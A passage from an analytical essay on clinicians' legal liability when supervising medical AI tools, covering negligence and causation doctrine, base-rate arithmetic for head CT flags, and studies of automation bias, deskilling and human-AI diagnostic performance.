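| AI right, clinician overrides | Yes | Depends on how she reached her decision and whether a competent colleague could have agreed | Often provable, because the AI had pointed to the problem |
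| AI wrong, clinician follows | Yes | Depends on whether a competent colleague would have checked and noticed | Often hard to prove, because a careful check might have missed the error too |
| AI wrong, clinician overrides | No | Rarely matters | No claim without harm |

Patients have a reason to sue in only two of the four situations. A radiologist who dismisses every flag from the head CT tool without looking will usually be right, because most flags are false alarms, and those cases will not reach court. The case that does will be one where the flag was correct, and she may sincerely say that her method had always worked before.

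When the radiologist makes her decision, nobody knows which row of the table applies. She has a scan, a highlighted spot and a percentage. A court has to judge her on that information, although by then everyone knows the patient had a bleed.

The table also leaves out the option of checking further before following or overriding the AI. A radiologist who doubts a flag can order a repeat scan or ask a colleague, and in a serious case that may be the only reasonable thing to do.

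### Customary care as the safe course

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) added a third variable, whether the AI recommends the customary treatment. In its example, a doctor consults an AI about the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) later presented a version of this case to potential jurors. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks, and the AI recommended either that or 4,500 mg.

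Three variables with two values each give eight outcomes, and the patient is injured in four of them. In two of these, the doctor gave 4,500 mg, either by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and she is probably liable in both. In the other two, she gave 900 mg and is protected from liability because that dose is customary, even though the AI had correctly recommended the higher dose in one of them.

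Price and colleagues concluded that doctors worried about liability should use AI "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They also recognized that if an AI is better than the doctor at choosing doses, its value lies in the cases where the two disagree, which is when the doctor had a legal reason to ignore it.

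The analysis is harder to apply to diagnosis because a head scan has no equivalent of the 900 mg dose. Customary care requires a radiologist to read the scan competently and report what she sees, with neither "bleed" nor "calcification" as the default answer. On the 2019 reasoning, she is safe from liability if she read the scan competently, whatever the AI displayed.

Custom can then change in two stages. Radiologists may first come to look at the AI's result routinely, so that one who never does so needs a reason. They may later come to act on it routinely, for example by sending every disputed flag to a second reader. The first custom does not imply the second, just as doctors routinely order blood tests but disregard results that make no sense for the patient.

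Price and colleagues predicted that relying on AI to depart from standard care would become a defence "well before" doctors became liable for rejecting its advice, according to HealthExec. This order makes sense because malpractice law accepts more than one way of practising. Many American courts protect a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession, and *Bolam* has a similar effect in England. While practice is changing, doctors can therefore cite whichever approach they followed, whether relying on AI or keeping to traditional care. Those who keep to traditional care lose that protection once no respectable group still practises that way, or once a court finds the approach illogical.

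That point still seems some way off. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Gerke repeated that confirmatory use was the safest "for now", though she expected jurors to start seeing reliance on AI as reasonable. Her team also held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, although many expected it to become so (Medical Economics, 2025). Eighteen surgeons are too few to represent medicine as a whole, and radiologists, who have far more AI tools, may get there sooner. Custom may also matter less than the 2019 analysis assumed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople and German doctors judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally reasonable.

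### Why a better average does not create a duty to defer

Some lawyers expect an AI's accuracy to determine what counts as negligent, whatever doctors customarily do. Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once a machine is "demonstrably superior" at a diagnostic task, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. Berz quotes them but disagrees, arguing that an AI's better average performance does not oblige a clinician to use it or accept its answer.

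Berz argues that doctors can rarely judge whether the patients in the validation study behind an AI's accuracy figure resemble their own. They don't know every detail of a drug trial either, but they can rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. She thinks AI certification does not yet give them comparable assurance.

Berz also objects to using the average doctor as the comparison, because an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question. Suppose the head CT tool finds 90 per cent of bleeds, the average radiologist finds 85 per cent and a specialist in brain imaging finds 95 per cent. A rule requiring every doctor to defer to the tool would make the specialist's patients worse off. Berz would therefore require proof that the AI's superiority was decisive for the particular patient and doctor, which she thinks patients will rarely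 be able to provide.

The argument that the tool may not be better than the clinician protects specialists more than it protects others. The standard of care is objective, so a radiologist who finds only 75 per cent of bleeds cannot ask the court to make allowances for her. The argument is also a poor defence for her because the tool clearly outperforms her, and by more than it outperforms the average radiologist.

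An AI could also be more accurate overall but less accurate for people with rare conditions, or for minorities who hardly appear in its training data. A general duty to defer to the AI would bind these patients' doctors too, and Berz objects to making these patients bear the risk so that the majority can benefit.

She does accept that deference could become the expected course, under conditions that mostly depend on institutions:

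- The use of the tool must be lawful and suitable for this patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the NHS, must have endorsed the tool. Over time, general acceptance within the profession could take the place of formal endorsement.
- The clinician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced this result. A display that gives only "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not do. Berz suggests adding the lesion's size and growth rate, the uncertainty of the estimate, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

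Even then, a clinician could override the AI, but she would need a clinical reason. Berz's duty is therefore closer to a duty to explain than a duty to obey. Somebody still has to decide which explanations are good enough, and a radiologist on a night shift can't research the tool's training data. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes that specialist societies write guidelines on when overriding an AI is justified, which would give courts a firmer standard than the testimony of two opposing experts.

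### The case for deferring anyway

The most serious challenge to Berz comes from an essay that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, adding a person to correct its errors tends to make the results worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, that found this pattern. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

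If this is right, it undermines the comparison between the AI and the individual doctor. Every radiologist who overrides a flag believes the tool is wrong. If such beliefs are mistaken more often than the tool is, her confidence is weak evidence that she is right in this case, and it would be strange to call relying on that confidence reasonable care.

Berz's condition that clinicians must be able to understand each output faces a separate objection. Proof that a treatment such as aspirin works can be enough to justify using it, even if doctors don't know why it works. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the equivalent position on AI the "Validation View". Its supporters add that explanations can mislead. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the AI but not which features of that part mattered, so the doctor tends to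 assume they were the ones she sees herself.

Holm rejects the Validation View, mainly because patients share in medical decisions. If an AI recommends a double mastectomy, the patient and her doctor need to know why it ranked that above the alternatives, which even a good validation study doesn't show. But Holm accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough. This seems true of detecting bleeding on a head scan, because whether there is blood inside the skull does not depend on what the patient values. The condition about understanding is therefore hardest to defend for detection tools.

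The *JAMA* essay has weaknesses as evidence. It acknowledges that most of the supporting studies used simulated cases. Co-author Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai, and co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Berz cites contrary evidence from a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes.

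The essay's conclusion also doesn't establish that a particular override was negligent. An average over all overrides combines the radiologist who dismissed a warning without checking it with one who found the flagged calcification on a 2023 scan that the AI never received. Evidence that overrides usually do harm could justify a hospital in removing people from a task or forbidding anyone to dismiss a flag alone. A radiologist who broke such a rule would have little defence. Without such a rule, the average doesn't show which radiologist was careless. The argument is therefore stronger against human review as a policy than against a particular clinician who had a reason to disagree.

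### What one flag is worth

Suppose the head CT tool analyses 1,000 scans, 1 per cent of which show a bleed. The tool flags 90 per cent of the scans that show a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the other scans unflagged (its specificity).

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 flags, 9 (about 8 per cent) are correct. These numbers are invented but realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent.

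Most flags are wrong because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. A 10 per cent error rate among 990 healthy people produces 99 false flags, while a 90 per cent detection rate among ten sick people produces only nine correct ones. Doctors often overlook this and treat a positive result from an accurate test as near proof of disease, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. Someone who works with the tool every day may make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct flags, because she sees eleven false alarms for every real bleed.

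When a disease is rare, a high proportion of correct answers is very weak evidence of care. A radiologist who called all 1,000 scans normal without opening them would be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the AI, but she would miss every bleed. A lawyer defending a radiologist who dismissed a flag without looking might correctly point out that there was a 92 per cent chance she was right, but that figure would do little to show that she had taken care.

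It is more useful to compare the risk with the time a check takes. The patient's chance of having a bleed is 1 in 100 before the AI examines the scan and 1 in 12 after the AI flags it. If a second look takes half a minute, checking all 108 flags takes 54 minutes, or six minutes for each real bleed. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of a precaution, and few precautions in medicine are less of a burden than a second look.

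An English case supports this reasoning. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor visited a man who was still unwell eight days after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital. The man had a bleed inside his skull and was left disabled. An expert defended the decision because the risk had been small. The judge rejected that opinion because the possible consequences were so grave, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence.

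The calculation doesn't show that a radiologist is negligent if she looks again and still dismisses the flag, since a reader who made no mistakes would dismiss 99 of the 108. Suppose she recognises eight of the nine bleeds and correctly clears 95 of the 99 false alarms. She has then dismissed 96 flags and been wrong once, so a patient whose flag she dismissed has about a 1 per cent chance of a bleed, roughly what it was before the AI was involved. If a colleague dismissed all 108 without looking again, each patient would still have the original 1 in 12 chance, though the software might record the dismissals in the same way.

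For the same reason, a high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Across the studies that *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites, clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts. A radiologist who supervised this head CT tool perfectly would override 92 per cent of its flags. To find out whether its radiologists are careless, a hospital has to examine what happened to the patients whose flags they dismissed.

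The share of flags that are correct depends on the patient group, so the 8 per cent figure does not apply to everyone. Among patients with a severe headache after a fall, perhaps one in ten has a bleed. In 1,000 such patients, the same tool would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag would be right half the time. A radiologist who dismissed it because "these are nearly always wrong" would be relying on a figure from a different group.

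### What negligent supervision looks like

A clinician is most clearly negligent when she follows the AI without checking for herself, for example by signing its report without opening the images, or by examining only the highlighted region and assuming that the rest is normal. Berz thinks the clinician may have to investigate further when the consequences could be grave and the AI gives no discernible reason for its result. The same applies when its explanation contradicts its conclusion, as when a tool reports a bleed but highlights a patch of bone. If an examination or laboratory test independently confirms the result, relying on it is ordinarily reasonable, even if nobody can explain how the AI reached it.

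How much a clinician must review herself depends on what the tool is for. In the example, reading the 892 unflagged scans would reveal at most one more bleed. At two minutes a scan, that would take about 30 hours, so a hospital will be tempted to skip it. If the tool is only an aid to a radiologist who reads every scan, skipping those scans is negligent. The system for diabetic eye disease was designed to work alone, and its trial involved no specialist re-reading at the point of care. A doctor who acts on its negative result hasn't missed a required check, because the system was meant to replace that check.

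Trusting the tool is a weaker excuse when a clinician has used it outside its intended purpose, for example by applying an adult tool to a child or, less obviously, by treating a sorting tool as a diagnostic one. Software that moves urgent scans up the list has not ruled out problems in the scans at the bottom, and Berz warns that such tools cannot excuse a clinician who misses something on those scans. Berz would also regard reliance as potentially negligent if nobody had validated the AI for the patient's group, or if it was known to give inconsistent results.

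A clinician who ignores a known failure is in a similar position. If the manual warns that the tool misses thin bleeds along the edge of the brain, a competent radiologist looks there herself. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says competent use includes recognising patients unlike those in the training data, understanding what the performance figures mean and spotting implausible results. The review compares this to the skill a doctor needs to use an ultrasound machine safely, and says institutions should provide the training. If the hospital received a warning about the tool and never passed it on, the hospital is mainly at fault.

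If the radiologist looks carefully and still can't decide, carrying on alone may be careless. Berz suggests that in emergency care or oncology, disagreements could go automatically to another human reviewer, especially when the AI is uncertain or the risk is high. Berz is wary of asking patients to choose between doctor and machine, because they usually can't assess either. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that the right response depends on the type of disagreement. A second radiologist can help decide whether a spot is blood, ideally before seeing the AI's conclusion, but whether a frail patient should have surgery for it depends partly on what the patient wants. Sending all 108 flags to a colleague would defeat the purpose of the tool, so escalation makes sense only for those still in doubt after a careful look.

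Unlike these failures, not recording a reason injures nobody. The record matters as evidence because two years later the radiologist will not remember one scan among thousands and, without a note, can only describe what she usually does.

### Proving that a careful check would have caught the error

Suppose the AI missed a bleed and the radiologist signed its negative result without opening the scan. The radiologist has clearly breached her duty of care, but the patient still has to prove that the radiologist would have seen the bleed if she had looked.

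The best evidence is the scan itself, but an expert who already knows where the bleed was will find it more easily than someone reading the scan normally. A fairer test would mix the scan with others and give them all to radiologists who don't know the outcome. If seven out of ten reported the bleed, the patient would have good evidence that a careful reader would probably have caught it. If only four did, her claim would probably fail. Uncomfortably, this lets a radiologist who did nothing at all escape liability whenever the AI's mistake was hard to see.

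Causation is easier to prove when the AI was right. A flag shows the radiologist where to look, so causation depends on how many competent readers would have recognised the bleed once it was pointed out. Perhaps eight in ten would, even if only four in ten would have found it unaided. A claim over the same faint bleed can therefore fail against a radiologist who accepted a false negative, even though it could succeed against one who dismissed a correct flag.

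The radiologist may argue that she would have dismissed the flag even if she had looked properly. Under *Bolitho*, this defence fails if no responsible radiologist could have dismissed the flag after a proper look, because she can't escape liability by saying that she would have made a second negligent mistake.

The patient must also prove the later steps, including that treatment would have worked. If a careful reader would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing the bleed, and prompt surgery would then have had a 70 per cent chance of preventing the damage, the overall chance of a good outcome would have been 49 per cent. Courts ordinarily decide each step separately and treat it as proved if it is more likely than not, so the patient could win even though the overall chance was below half.

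A patient who claims that the hospital failed to monitor the tool must also show that monitoring would have revealed the fall in accuracy before her scan, that the hospital would have acted on it, and that this would have changed her treatment. That is plausible if the tool had been deteriorating for a year, but if a faulty update arrived the night before the scan, even an excellent monthly audit would have come too late.

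Patients may ask the court to infer negligence from the AI's error alone. Berz doubts this will work, because even validated systems make mistakes and control over them is divided among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Patients have a better argument under the English rule that a gap in the evidence can count against whoever wrongly created it. The rule helped the worker in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), whose employer had breached its duty to measure noise levels. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, and the court refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted.

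If a trust deletes AI logs it had a duty to keep, the court might accept the patient's account of what the tool displayed, or infer that the radiologist barely looked. But those inferences mostly concern the breach. The scan usually survives, and if most competent radiologists who read it without knowing the outcome still see nothing, the claim will probably fail despite the missing logs.

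## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Every oversight duty is based on the assumption that a competent clinician will usually notice when the AI is wrong. Courts rely on the same assumption when they ask whether a careful check would have caught an error. Researchers have tested this by showing clinicians wrong AI output and counting how many follow it. Clinicians still reached the right answer in about a fifth to about three-quarters of cases, depending on the study and their experience. Accuracy depends heavily on who is checking and how easily they can verify the output.

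### Wrong advice about images

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the supposed AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

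These falls in accuracy overstate the harm from bad advice, because they are measured against accuracy with good advice rather than with none. Without help, the radiologists would presumably have rated some of the mammograms that the AI got right wrongly too. They also had to pick the exact category, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate.

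An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes is closer to the case of the missed bleed. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The study had very few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the result is a problem for any hospital that expects its radiologists to find what the tool misses, because they may find fewer of those lesions with the tool than without it.

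Clinicians also follow wrong output in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* (2026) cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the patient received unnecessary drugs. They did much better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but many patients were still left with the wrong diagnosis.

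### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

In an experiment in China, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it. The researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the mistakes made with the AI to automation bias, meaning that the clinician was right without the AI but followed its wrong diagnosis when using it.

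That percentage sounds worse than it is. The clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes in 8,000 readings without the AI and 290 with it, and automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290. The published breakdown also shows what happened when the AI was wrong:

| Share of all 8,000 AI-assisted readings | Clinician's final diagnosis right | Clinician's final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.3% | 0.6% |
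| AI wrong | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings, and clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. They rarely changed a correct AI diagnosis to a wrong one. The human check clearly added safety here, because clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

The conditions made the AI's errors easier to catch, since each clinician had one ligament to judge, knew they were being tested, and had just seen examples of the AI failing. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company. Perhaps the most worrying result is that all 20 of the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, but these clinicians did not recognise it in themselves despite the warning.

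### Wrong advice in words

Checking a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning from a language model takes longer than looking at a highlighted spot, and may require nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were unaided.

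*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average across all six cases, so the effect on the three cases with errors was probably larger.

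Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at which of the AI's errors doctors miss. They built CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites its sources, and tested it with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With CORA's help, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

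In 48 of these decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept her own answer in 31 of them. She did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where she judged that none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where she judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. It may be easier to find a source for a wrong answer that is nearly right. In either case, a doctor who rejects badly supported answers will feel that she is checking carefully while missing the more plausible errors.

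### Experience and training

Experienced clinicians are misled by the AI less often, but still too often to be relied on to catch its errors. In the knee MRI study, the AI misled sports medicine specialists an average of 1.6 times each over 200 scans, compared with 4.5 times for other orthopaedic doctors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found much less bias among the more advanced trainees, though the paper recommends larger studies to confirm this. In the mammography experiment, however, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong.

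Hospitals have difficulty deciding who should use these tools. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, points to evidence that junior doctors benefit most from correct AI alerts but are also the most likely to be misled by incorrect ones. A junior doctor alone on a night shift may therefore benefit most from the head CT tool and be least able to supervise it.

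There is only weak evidence on whether training helps clinicians catch the AI's errors. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to those errors. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) interprets the wider research as showing that training has helped some overseers, but inconsistently.

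Wrong advice from people can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. A second reader should therefore look at a doubtful scan before hearing the first radiologist's view or seeing the AI's.

### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can't supervise an AI for long if using it erodes her ability to do the task herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at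 least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The researchers told The Hospitalist that all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, and that the extra work could have made doctors less thorough. Fewer than half of the later procedures took place without AI, and the patients in that group may have differed from earlier patients. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

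Later evidence is more reassuring. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the studies inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Researchers in Norway also studied the question prospectively in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which the national registry already collects. This measure could miss a decline in finding the smallest adenomas, where AI adds many of its extra detections.

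Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven, and the Polish study does not show whether it lasts or extends to radiologists. It would matter most when the software fails, because the hospital would then need someone who can still read a head scan unaided.

### Where clinicians with AI do better

Some of the largest trials are encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk, and most mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two. Sánchez summarises the results:

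| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). But the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra detections did not come with a new group of missed tumours.

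*Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised colonoscopy trials in which AI increased the proportion of patients with a detected adenoma by a fifth in relative terms. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation bias makes AI assistance dangerous overall.

Good results from a clinician and an AI working together don't show that the clinician catches the AI's errors. The team can do well even if the clinician accepts nearly every error, as long as the AI makes few of them and finds a lot that the clinician would have missed. The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so its results don't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

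### Where the AI alone does better

Trials of language models have often tested the AI alone as well, and the doctors have done poorly by comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

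More recent trials show larger gains from assistance, but the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone remains. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. The pattern is similar in Chanda's dermatology study. CORA was right about 88 per cent of the time on the questions that three doctors rated, whereas doctors using CORA averaged 82.6 per cent across the whole study.

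*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. It used 100 cases adapted from general doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in these cases by how much good or harm each would do. In a randomised crossover study, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored below the plans of leading models working alone.

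Transcripts suggest why. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. They also had good ideas that it lacked. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added all its recommendations, appropriate or not, to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI. The scoring favours this strategy because the grading software treated any unstated step as an omission, and doctors may leave out steps they consider obvious.

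The AI's failures in this study were also mostly omissions. Across the systems tested, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80 per cent of these errors were failures to recommend something. Omissions are hard to supervise because a doctor may question a dangerous dose she sees on the screen, but if the AI leaves out a blood test, she has to think of it herself.

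### Does a human check add safety?

These trials cast doubt on the value of a human check, but they don't test it directly. The doctors wrote their own answers and could use the AI as a reference, whereas a supervising clinician starts from the AI's output and changes what she thinks is wrong. The cases were also written summaries, so someone had already questioned the patient and decided what was relevant. A model that scores 92 per cent on such summaries might do worse with a confused patient who forgets to mention her blood thinner.

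Whether a clinician's check reduces errors overall depends on the share of AI errors that clinicians correct and the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. In the knee MRI experiment, the AI was wrong in about 91 of every 1,000 readings. Clinicians corrected 61 of those errors and introduced about 6 new ones, so the check prevented a net 55 wrong diagnoses. If the AI improved until it was wrong in only 10 of every 1,000 readings, and clinicians corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, they would correct about 7 errors and introduce about 7, so the check would not reduce errors overall.

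The real rates would change as the AI became more accurate. Clinicians might override it less often, and so turn fewer correct outputs into wrong ones. But its remaining errors would probably be harder to spot, and people who almost never see an error tend to stop looking for one. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a bleed is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. A hospital could reasonably keep a check that causes several false alarms for each bleed it catches.

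Sánchez suggests that AI assistance works best where the clinician can easily check the output, as with a marked spot on a mammogram, and worst where checking it means redoing the reasoning. No trial has tested this directly, but it fits most of the results. If Sánchez is right, the same legal duty to oversee can be a real safeguard for an AI that reads images but close to a formality for one that writes treatment plans.

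### What improves oversight

Many experts recommend that clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's. For example, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) advises an independent first assessment, along with practice on deliberately wrong recommendations. The direct evidence for this is limited. All the doctors in Chanda's study answered first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. Everett's trial found gains whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. Reading first may help more with errors of omission, since a radiologist who has already written down a suspected bleed is less likely to drop it when the tool flags nothing. The eye-tracking results suggest that some findings lost this way could be saved, though the study did not test whether reading first would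 save them.

Another popular idea is to display the AI's uncertainty, which RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiment, listed among possible safeguards. Clinicians in the knee MRI study saw a confidence level with a warning colour, and the researchers had told them that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. In part of the low-confidence range, they still did worse with the AI than without it. The researchers then estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but also lost 3.2 per cent of the helpful corrections. This simulation used the same data that produced the rule for hiding diagnoses, so the rule needs testing on new data, but withholding a doubtful diagnosis looks more promising than labelling it.

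A more prominent warning might also work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. This is the best evidence so far that design can reduce automation bias, though the true effect could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Because half the cases contained errors, the warnings were useful unusually often. If most red lights were false alarms, doctors might soon ignore them, as they already ignore many clinical alerts.

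Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch the AI's errors. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* covers an experiment in which doctors saw AI advice with either "local" explanations, which highlight part of the image, or "global" ones, which show similar past cases. When the AI was right, accuracy was 92.8 per cent with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was about 25 per cent with either kind. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Explanations accompanied better results when the model was sound, but did not fully offset the damage when it was deliberately biased.

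None of these experiments varied the workload, so they don't show how many scans a radiologist can safely supervise in a night. Time clearly matters, though. With the AI, the non-specialists in the knee MRI study cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds, while the specialists barely sped up. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs knowledge, the power to intervene, and enough self-control to keep her attention on the task. A radiologist on her 150th scan may lack only the self-control. MASAI shows that AI can free a great deal of reading time, but the hospital decides whether to use that time for more careful checks or to schedule fewer radiologists.

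Audits find failures that no individual clinician can see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system from Epic, a maker of electronic records, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the system against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez proposes that hospitals also track how often clinicians disagree with the AI and test how well clinicians perform without it, but accepts that nobody has yet shown that these indicators make patients safer.

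A second AI could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could reduce harmful errors, provided that the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies worked better than having a single company's models review their own work, probably because models from different companies shared fewer mistakes. AI review doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by people, but it could show those people where to look. The traffic light in the trial with 72 doctors did this with ratings from three other language models. If all the models shared an error, the doctor would see a green light beside the wrong advice.

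## How jurors judge clinicians who had AI help

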